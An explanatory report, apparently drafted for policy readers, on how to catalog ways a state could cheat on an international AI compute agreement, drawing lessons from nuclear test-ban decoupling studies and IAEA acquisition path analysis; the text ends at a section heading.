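# Cataloging the ways a party could cheat on an international AI agreement

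## What would an AI agreement restrict, and how could a breach be seen?

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty, or several, in which states accept limits on the AI systems that anyone under their jurisdiction may build. Its supporters mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which its makers might be unable to control. States that sign would not simply trust each other to comply, so the agreement would also need verification, meaning ways for each party to check what the others are doing. The designers of that verification need to know the possible evasion routes, which are sequences of steps by which a party could do what the agreement forbids without anyone finding out. A catalog of evasion routes lists them and estimates the cost, detectability and payoff of each. Detectability is the probability that verifiers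 discover the evasion within a stated time, given stated measures. Payoff is the capability the cheater gains before discovery, compared with what compliant parties have.

No binding limit of this kind exists, so a catalog can only work from proposed agreements. Diplomacy picked up in 2026. Before the United States and China met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to use the meeting to gain time for AI control to catch up with AI development. The US then announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI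 "always under human control" ("The AI arms race has a new front", Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight ("UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", Al Jazeera, November 2026). As reported, none of these statements limits what anyone may train.

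### Why most proposals regulate computing

A current AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training consists of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), and their total number measures the size of the training run. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast the hardware works.

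Governments would like to limit what the finished system can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer such a rule too in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But they say nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Some still consider limits based on capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for instance, discusses controlling when developers may build AIs above a specified capability level. But most of the worked-out agreements limit computing instead, as a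 proxy for capability.

An advantage of the proxy is that inspectors can count it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while hardware does neither. He compares large amounts of computing to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Training near the frontier takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that high-bandwidth memory. The paper uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has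 traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Arms controllers usually start with less information, but the owners of the other 4.5 million chips have not been traced.

Computing power remains a proxy for capability, and the amount needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all provide for revising their limits.

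### How much computing the numbers mean

Proposals count hardware in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Scher and colleagues define one as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15. A training run uses perhaps half of a chip's nominal speed, but less precise 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles that speed, which offsets the loss. This makes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip a reasonable working figure, though a slightly optimistic one.

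A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one task. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, takes 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At the same rate, in about four months, 100 chips perform 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 perform 10^25, and 100,000 perform 10^27.

### The limits in four proposals

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors a training run or a cluster. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed level of computing. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give figures for the limit. One of the four is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

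| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed, reported or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP; clusters of 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

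The 10^25 FLOP prohibition that Koopmanschap and Barten list is less firm than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues give that number only as an example of what regulators propose, an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny. Their paper is mainly about how to enforce a limit, wherever negotiators set it.

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest and most detailed rules. A party must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the US and China must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The lower cap on further training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download and cannot be recalled, but the cap limits how much anyone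 may improve them.

The same draft separately requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, meaning one the party has reported to the verifiers. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on one task. Parties have 120 days to find all such clusters and submit a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which they then update at least every 90 days. They must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

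The limit is 16 because few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so the rule leaves hobbyists alone, and because an undeclared cluster just under the limit would need an impractical two years to reach the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight, but they expect even 16 to be hard to enforce, since small clusters are much harder to find than large ones.

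Aguirre draws the boundary differently, counting all the computing that contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model whose outputs served as its training data. He would also cap the computing speed used to run a finished system at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly what 100,000 H100s deliver. When he wrote, no one had trained a model that reached his training cap. He prefers graduated rules below that cap, and describes *A Narrow Path* as the more centralized plan because it would put all frontier development under a single international body. He endorses that plan too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

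High limits are much easier to police than low ones. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, someone with 100 hidden chips could commit a serious breach within four months, while under a limit of 10^27 FLOP the same breach would take 100,000 chips, which would require a very large industrial site. But a high limit also permits more training, and Aguirre concedes that his cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they want a margin against better algorithms. I do not think either choice is obviously wrong, but a catalog of ways to cheat written for one limit cannot simply be reused for the other.

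### Three ways to look for a breach

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reduce the possible breaches to two kinds, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. They want verifiers to be very likely to detect a breach, and to do so before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage. They group their ten verification methods into three classes according to whose cooperation the verifiers need.

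Five of the methods need no consent from the suspect. Arms controllers call such methods national technical means. The term traditionally covers satellites and signals interception, but Wasil and colleagues extend it to whistleblowers, who can report things that nobody could detect from outside. The other four methods rely on signatures, the observable traces that an activity leaves. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect the chips' heat in infrared. Analysts can estimate how much computing goes on inside a building from the electricity that flows into it. Customs records may show a region importing far more chips than its declared sites could use, and banks can flag large purchases of AI hardware. These four methods are coarse. Energy figures, for example, may reveal only large violations, and none of the four directly shows what a chip is computing.

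Unless an insider talks, inspectors have to go inside to find that out, and the suspected state has to let them in. Wasil and colleagues list inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, check how many a factory makes, interview staff and read the records of training runs. They can learn more this way than from satellite images, though perhaps less than one would expect, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions with an old model or training a forbidden new one. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to tell the difference.

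The remaining two methods require such changes to the hardware, so they depend on chip makers as well as governments. One uses chips that report their location, and the other uses chips that send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Aguirre explains that location can be checked because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a coded query within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometers of the station that sent it. A chip that can prove what it has been computing is harder to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would withstand a capable state trying to break them in secret, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. For this reason, they propose in their draft to gather the chips in places that inspectors can visit.

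Wasil and colleagues hope that each method will catch breaches that others miss, and do not claim that any one is enough by itself. They describe their list as a first step, not yet tested against a determined opponent. They sketch one way to evade each method and ask others to study evasion more thoroughly.

### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

A state can also break an agreement openly. It can expel the inspectors, announce that it is leaving and start training the next day. North Korea once belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and has since acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They rely on export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions against overt violations and, as a last resort, on disrupting the project.

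Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a state's attempt to reach a forbidden capability after openly withdrawing from an agreement. How long this would take matters because it is the time other states have to stop it. A country that already has data centers full of AI chips might succeed quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose keeping the chips, to preserve safe uses of AI, and trust that verification and the will to enforce the rules will be enough.

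The catalog excludes open withdrawal because an evasion route involves concealment. But the option to withdraw can make some evasion routes more useful to a party. If a party kept a few thousand undeclared chips and later withdrew, it would have a head start that the others had not planned for, even if it had never used the chips for a forbidden training run.

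## How did nuclear analysts list and test ways to cheat?

Arms controllers have studied ways to cheat on nuclear agreements since the 1950s, and the people designing AI verification have borrowed from their work. The longest-running effort concerns bans on nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect the waves from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometers away, so analysts studied whether a cheater could make those waves too weak to notice or disguise them as something else.

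### Muffling a nuclear explosion

In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter worked out how a cheater might weaken the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test. In an ordinary test, the device is packed tightly in rock, and much of its energy melts and crushes the rock, which produces strong waves. If the device explodes in a large, deep cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. As long as the cavity walls spring back without permanent damage, the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this cavity decoupling. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic waves.

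A rule named after Latter limits the pressure on the cavity wall to half the pressure from the weight of the rock above, or ½ρgh, where ρ is the rock's density, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the depth. In salt a kilometer down, the limit is about 100 atmospheres. The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the explosion's yield, so larger explosions soon require very large excavations. The United States presented the idea at test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union.

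American scientists then tested Latter's idea. In 1964 they set off Salmon, a tightly packed explosion of 5.3 kilotons (equivalent to 5,300 tons of TNT), in a salt dome in Mississippi. It left a roughly spherical cavity about 17 meters in radius, and in 1966 they exploded a second device, Sterling, inside it. Sterling had a yield of 0.38 kilotons, but its seismic waves resembled those of a packed explosion of about 5 tons. The idea worked, though less well than the models implied. The National Research Council, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), gives the decoupling factor as about 72, while a calculation made just before the test had predicted about 125.

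A Soviet test at Azgir in 1976 suggested that a large explosion would be even harder to hide. The device yielded 8 to 10 kilotons, which was too much for its cavity, created by an earlier explosion. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling give a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for the Azgir test, but measurements at the distant stations gave only 12 to 15. Seismometers as far away as Canada recorded the test, and according to news reports at the time, analysts promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

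The Sterling and Azgir nuclear tests, both in salt, provide almost all the direct evidence on decoupling. Nobody has tried to decouple a nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is far more common than thick salt. Small chemical explosions in hard rock produced decoupling factors of 20 to 40.

### Everything a cheater must get right

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, examined evasion in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The report lists ten questions that a country would have to answer to cheat by cavity decoupling. They include whether it has suitable rock in a remote enough place, whether it can dig the cavity and dispose of the excavated material in secret, and whether radioactive gas will leak out. The country must also consider whether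 the device might yield more than planned and overload the cavity, whether everyone involved will keep quiet, and whether it can repeat all this as often as a weapons program requires.

Some of these problems have known solutions, and specialists confidently say that they could solve others, but the cheater has to solve all of them in the same project. If there were ten independent obstacles and a 90 percent chance of overcoming each, the scheme would succeed only about 35 percent of the time. The Academy does not attach probabilities to its questions, and real obstacles are not independent, but the example shows why a scheme can look easy to each specialist and still probably fail.

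This reasoning led the National Academy of Sciences to conclude that nobody could reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Seismometers could detect ordinary explosions of about 100 tons in most places, so a decoupling factor of 70 would seem to let a cheater hide 7 kilotons, but the Academy rejected that figure as implausible. Its lower limit is a judgment, not the result of a formula, though readers can inspect the list of obstacles that supports it. The Academy admits that monitoring experts have struggled to agree on a maximum. Claims that a cheater could hide 20 or even 50 kilotons are easier to reject, because those yields divided by 70 would still look like explosions of roughly 290 and 710 tons, well above the detection limit.

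Both reports take only one other scheme seriously, which is to hide a test among the blasts at a large mine. Mines normally fire many small charges in sequence, so their seismic signals are weaker and longer than that of a single explosion. A nuclear test would stand out unless its yield was below about a tenth of the mine's total charge, which in practice limits a hidden test to 10 to 50 tons. Frequent blasting also gives seismologists many normal signals to compare with an unusual one.

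The National Research Council explains why it dropped the other schemes. A cheater might wait for an earthquake to cover the test, but nobody can predict earthquakes, and modern instruments can separate the two signals. A series of explosions timed to imitate an earthquake might have worked against the methods of 40 years earlier, which compared waves at only two periods. The United States tried to absorb the energy of some small tests by putting carbon in the cavity, without success. The broken rock left by an old nuclear test might weaken a new test's waves, but those sites are known, and the rock is likely to leak radioactive gas.

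### The cheater's odds and gains

Verifiers usually quote the yield they would detect nine times out of ten. The National Research Council points out that a cheater who fears the consequences would want to be caught at most one time in ten, and would therefore have to test at about a third of that yield. In one of its examples, the two yields are 90 tons and 35 tons. Repeated testing raises the risk of being caught. Someone with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two and a 73 percent chance of hiding three. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which overstates the chance of detection. If the first test escapes notice because nearby stations are poor, a second test at the same place would probably escape too.

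The 2012 report takes better regional monitoring into account and concludes that a cheater in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep a test below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to hold the chance of detection under 10 percent. It then describes what a country with long testing experience would gain from tests of different sizes.

| Yield | Could a cheater hide it? | What an experienced country might gain |
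|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Safety tests and checks on some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Perhaps, depending on location | Low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Less likely, even with decoupling | Proof tests of compact weapons |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | Some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | New kinds of strategic weapons |

The first row describes a gap in verification. Known remote methods can hardly detect such tests, which might help Russia maintain its stockpile. But the committee found no significant advantage that a state would gain from them. To deploy new types of strategic weapons, Russia or China would probably need several tests of multiple kilotons each, which verifiers would likely detect. Without the last column, the catalog would have made the smallest tests look like the treaty's worst weakness. The report did not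 persuade everyone, and *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) describes continuing disagreement among defense experts.

### Three inspections or seven

A government cannot decide whether to sign a treaty solely from a limit on what a cheater could hide, even a well-supported one. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, which is the technical capability, from verification, which is about whether that capability is good enough to maintain security.

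In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating on-site inspections for a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. He reads both as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, since inspections could catch cheating but also gave foreigners a chance to spy. The Arms Control Association (2025) also attributes the talks' failure to the number of inspections, though Daley mentions disagreements about procedures and wording too. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

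Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of nuclear verification politics, describes how both sides of the test ban debate later used cavity decoupling in their arguments. Supporters of a full ban stressed how hard the scheme would be to carry out. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. A catalog of ways to evade an AI agreement could be used the same way, because an analyst who assumes the worst at every step can make any agreement look unverifiable.

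Better instruments have not ended the argument over suspected tests. In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty's organization, said that its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on June 22, 2020, in the broad region of China's former test site. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes him as saying that the network can identify possible tests of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone. On-site inspections might determine the cause, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that by August a US official was citing suspected Chinese tests as a reason to prepare for American ones.

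### Mapping every path to a bomb

A test ban forbids one kind of event. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more like an AI agreement, because it permits a large industry and forbids one use of it. States without nuclear weapons may run reactors and enrich uranium for energy, but the same technology can produce material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three things that inspectors must be able to detect in most of these states:

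- diversion of declared nuclear material
- undeclared production or processing at declared facilities
- undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country

The agency uses acquisition path analysis to decide where to look. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes four steps. Analysts first gather information on a state's past, present and planned nuclear industry. They then identify and draw every technically plausible path to weapons material, assess each part of a path against the state's capabilities, and estimate how long each path would take. If a state has a reactor but no plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, one path would be to take fuel from the reactor and build a secret separation plant. The analysts would have to estimate how long both would take.

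The agency uses the results to plan inspections. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018) describes a list of paths ranked by how attractive they would be to the state, which the agency uses to set objectives and choose its measures. In *PATHFINDER*, Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) present newer software that sets targets for detecting individual steps and calculates how often and how intensively inspectors must act to meet them.

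The IAEA insists that the analysis involves no judgment about whether a state intends to cheat. This helps the agency treat states consistently and lets analysts study a friendly country's options without accusing it of anything. The agency also has a practical reason to rank paths, since the number of facilities it inspects is growing faster than its resources. But ranking draws attention away from paths that look slow or unattractive, which makes them more attractive to a cheater.

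### The route that few people watched

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret program to enrich uranium electromagnetically. This method sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms needed for a bomb slightly more than those of the heavier ones. The United States had used it to help make the Hiroshima bomb but abandoned it after World War II because it required so much electricity and labor. Most analysts had considered the method obsolete and paid it little attention.

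Iraq cared less about the technology's inefficiency than about being able to get it. Much of the American work on it was public, and exporters did not control the necessary equipment closely. A state with plenty of money and few suppliers might reasonably prefer a wasteful method, but the analysts had assumed that a cheater would want the most efficient one.

A poor ranking was only part of the failure. According to the IAEA, analysts had used path analysis to plan inspections since the 1980s, so the agency already had the method. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, emphasizes the design of the inspection system, which focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite the inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening them. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for an Additional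 Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places in states that accept it. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, but a state that had fooled it completely would not appear in the record.

The test-ban reports dropped most of the schemes they listed because those schemes would not work or because existing sensors would catch them. In the Iraqi case, however, analysts neglected electromagnetic enrichment because it was expensive, even though it worked. For AI, this difference suggests keeping a costly or old-fashioned route on the list unless there is evidence that it would fail or that verifiers would notice it.

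### What carries over to AI

According to Baker, nuclear and AI verification both involve governments and companies, commercial and military secrets, determined state opponents, and national stocks of equipment with peaceful uses. The IAEA's three kinds of cheating correspond closely to removing chips from declared sites, running forbidden training at those sites, and operating unreported data centers. Analysts can treat the size of a training run like a bomb's yield, asking what a cheater would gain at each size and whether anyone would notice. Hiding a data center, like hiding a decoupled nuclear test, would require many things to go right at once.

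AI development produces no equivalent of the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which cross borders without anyone's permission. A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for these waves and other traces of a nuclear explosion. A data center gives off heat and draws power, but it does so whether or not its work is permitted. AI verifiers do have more time to detect a violation, because a large training run can last for months while an explosion is over in an instant. If they had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the site each month, they would have a 47 percent chance of finding it within six months. But the monthly chances are not independent, just as they are not for repeated nuclear tests at one location, because a site that looks innocent in January will probably look innocent in June.

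AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The National Research Council found little new information about decoupling in the decade before 2012, so analysts could refine the same estimates for years. In AI, better algorithms keep making any compute threshold less effective, and Daley points out that reasoning models can also gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer, without a new training run. Estimates of how much a party could gain by cheating would therefore need frequent revision. Scientists took two decades to develop and test the basis for the test ban's monitoring system. Daley proposes much shorter cycles, in which government agencies, AI developers, chip makers and independent scientists test what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

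Detecting cheating quickly matters more for AI than it did for test bans. After a single nuclear test, a country may still need further tests and must build its weapons one by one. But an AI model can be copied as soon as training ends, so verifiers who discover the run later may be unable to recover every copy.

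## How is a list of cheating routes for an AI agreement drawn up?

AI governance researchers have published much longer lists of ways to verify an agreement than of ways to cheat on one. Their work suggests a procedure for cataloging the ways to cheat. The analyst specifies the rule that a cheater would break, describes the cheater, divides the possible evasion routes into categories that together cover every case, writes an entry for each route, and asks outsiders what is missing.

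### Fixing the rule

An activity counts as cheating only if a rule forbids it, so the wording of the agreement determines which routes belong in the catalog. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement might only cap the number of AI chips each party owns. Verifiers would then look for undeclared chips and could ignore what the declared ones compute. If the agreement limited training runs, they would also have to check what the declared chips compute.

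The rule must also define an AI chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have as much computing power as 33 H100s. At that rate, about 50 gaming cards would exceed the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so negotiators must either cover gaming hardware or accept this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis and do not say whether someone could cheat with them.

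Vague wording can create a loophole, a lawful way to get the result that negotiators wanted to prevent. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines two domestic thresholds for such loopholes. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trained it further, or fine-tuned it, with another 5 × 10^25, each stage would stay below the US threshold but the total would exceed it. The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the total.

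Pistillo and Villalobos discuss four such techniques and suggest a correction for each.

| Technique | What the wording leaves open | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Whether the US order counts it | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Reusing a model to train another, as in distillation | Whether earlier training counts if the first model was below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
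| Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it | Whether the US order adds the two stages together | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Using more computing when the model answers | Neither law counts it | Count it, since 100 to 1,000 times more can usually replace about 99% of the training |

The corrections are rough. The 15 percent figure comes from an estimate that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2 percent once it uses 14.4 percent as much computing as the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

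Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how much can depend on which computing regulators count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a full count would include the computing used to train both models and to produce the outputs, but current policies typically count only the new model's training. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computing. Aguirre's broader way of counting would close this gap in principle.

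Careful drafting can remove some loopholes before anyone uses them. *Article II* of another draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so fine-tuning is included. The article also counts operations both as 16-bit equivalents and as a raw total, and uses whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by choosing a different number format. But the definition of a training run does not by itself cover extra computing when a model answers, because answering leaves the parameters unchanged.

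A rule can also forbid something clearly and still be hard to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found this problem in its own draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues. The draft's definition of a cluster already ruled out secret training across many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cheater could keep thousands of chips in groups too small to need registration. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

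MIRI therefore added a memory limit. Owners must now also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This matters for slower chips with plenty of memory, such as Nvidia's older A100, which does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100 but can carry the same 80 gigabytes. About 50 A100s would fit under the old limit, but only 16 fit under the new one. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles a cheater's costs and requires five times as many sites. Those figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so they are less certain than the legal point.

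### Describing the cheater

Analysts need to specify who is cheating before they can usefully estimate a route's cost or detectability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a government that has physical access to its own chips and might spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on deceiving the verifiers. They want verification to raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They warn against assuming that a state could only train models the way companies do now, since companies often choose a method because it saves some money. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they dismissed electromagnetic enrichment as too wasteful.

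Other cheaters would have less money and different weaknesses. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three kinds:

- a secret national project, which verifiers may not know exists
- an established AI developer, which they know about and which generally obeys the law
- academics or other researchers with few resources, who may act for ideological reasons

Verifiers can put auditors inside a known developer, but they have to find a secret project before they can inspect it. Criminal penalties would discourage many private researchers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But penalties would do little to discourage a government that had ordered the work.

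The number of chips a cheater needs also depends on how long it can wait. A party that needs 100 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in four months would need only 32 if it took a year. Fewer chips are easier to hide, but the verifiers would have three times as long to find them.

Tolerance for risk is harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues assume that a rational cheater would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If verifiers had a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating on each of three routes and a 20 percent chance on a fourth, their chance of catching the cheater would be about 20 percent. But Baker and colleagues note that a cheater might accept more risk if the fourth route were the slowest or most expensive. A government that planned to leave the agreement next year might care more about speed than secrecy. The catalog therefore needs estimates of cost and time as well as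 detectability, and an analyst may have to rank the routes separately for different cheaters.

### Dividing up the possibilities

One way to make sure that no route is missing is to ask where the forbidden capability came from. If it came from a large training run, the chips belonged either to the cheating party or to someone else, and verifiers either knew about the party's own chips or did not. If there was no large training run, the capability came from somewhere else. This gives four groups of routes:

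- The party uses its own undeclared chips, either in one hidden data center or at many small sites. It may have kept old chips off the register, diverted declared ones or made new ones in secret.
- The party uses its declared chips for something it has not reported, or reports falsely what they did.
- The party uses chips that belong to others, for example by renting them from a foreign cloud company.
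- The party gains the capability without a large training run, by copying other developers' models, building on their research or finding better methods of its own.

Baker and colleagues use a similar chain of either-or questions, but they start from what a party declares. They adapted it from the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Verifiers must confirm four things:

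- The party really did what it declared.
- What it declared was allowed.
- It made no undeclared use of its declared clusters.
- It has no undeclared clusters.

If all four are true, then the party has not used large amounts of computing to break the rules. Baker and colleagues tested whether their division was logically complete in this sense, whether it could represent existing proposals, and whether it was more complex than necessary.

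The proof by Baker and colleagues covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scale partly because checks on smaller clusters would intrude on consumer hardware. Under the 10^27 FLOP limits in some proposals, nearly every hidden training run of concern would be that large. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues, 100 chips would be enough for such a run, and a party could cheat without violating any of the four conditions. Baker and colleagues also track chips rather than models or algorithms, because chips have fewer other uses and take up more space. Their division of cheating routes therefore leaves out stolen models. They discuss renting chips from countries outside the agreement as a separate problem.

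An earlier study by Baker covers chips in more detail, listing the ways they could reach undeclared locations. A factory might report fewer chips than it made, use undeclared machines, or be undeclared. Someone might also remove chips from a data center or warehouse, from a shipment, or from a plant that claimed to have destroyed them. Baker argues that the list is complete because any chip at an undeclared location was either made in secret or moved from a declared location.

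That argument works for chips made after reporting begins. But a party may already own chips when it joins the agreement and never declare them. These chips were not made in secret, and they never left a declared location. The gap could be large, because Epoch AI has not traced the owners of millions of existing chips. Baker's second list partly fills this gap by covering places where a party could keep hidden chips. It includes undeclared data centers and four ways to hide chips inside declared ones: among the other chips in a server room, in areas that supposedly contain none, in secret rooms, and by moving them during an inspection. Both lists deal with where chips are and don't cover what they compute.

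Koopmanschap and Barten treat old chips separately from new ones. They divide verification into three tasks: finding existing chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and preventing violations at those facilities. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure for chips already at monitored facilities, 11 for new chips and only eight for finding existing ones. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding existing chips. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

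The number of measures does not show how well they work, and one good way to find hidden chips might be worth more than several poor ones. Still, judging by the count, researchers seem to have given more thought to the chips verifiers can already see. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and they do not analyze how the United States and China would check each other. Their analysis therefore does not cover a government that deliberately misreports its own inspections.

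Banned research does not fit naturally into any of these chip-based divisions. Scher catalogs 28 measures for verifying limits on it, from protecting whistleblowers to reviewing computer code. His work also shows why an analyst should consider combinations of routes. For example, a party might develop a better training method on a small secret cluster and then use it on large declared clusters. Inspectors who only counted chips and operations at the declared clusters might see nothing wrong, so Scher suggests also reviewing the training code for unfamiliar methods.

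Small violations can also add up. If verifiers can overlook as many as 1,000 chips in each of two branches, a party could hide almost 2,000 in total. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a smaller limit for each branch, such as half the overall limit when there are two.

### Starting from routes instead of methods

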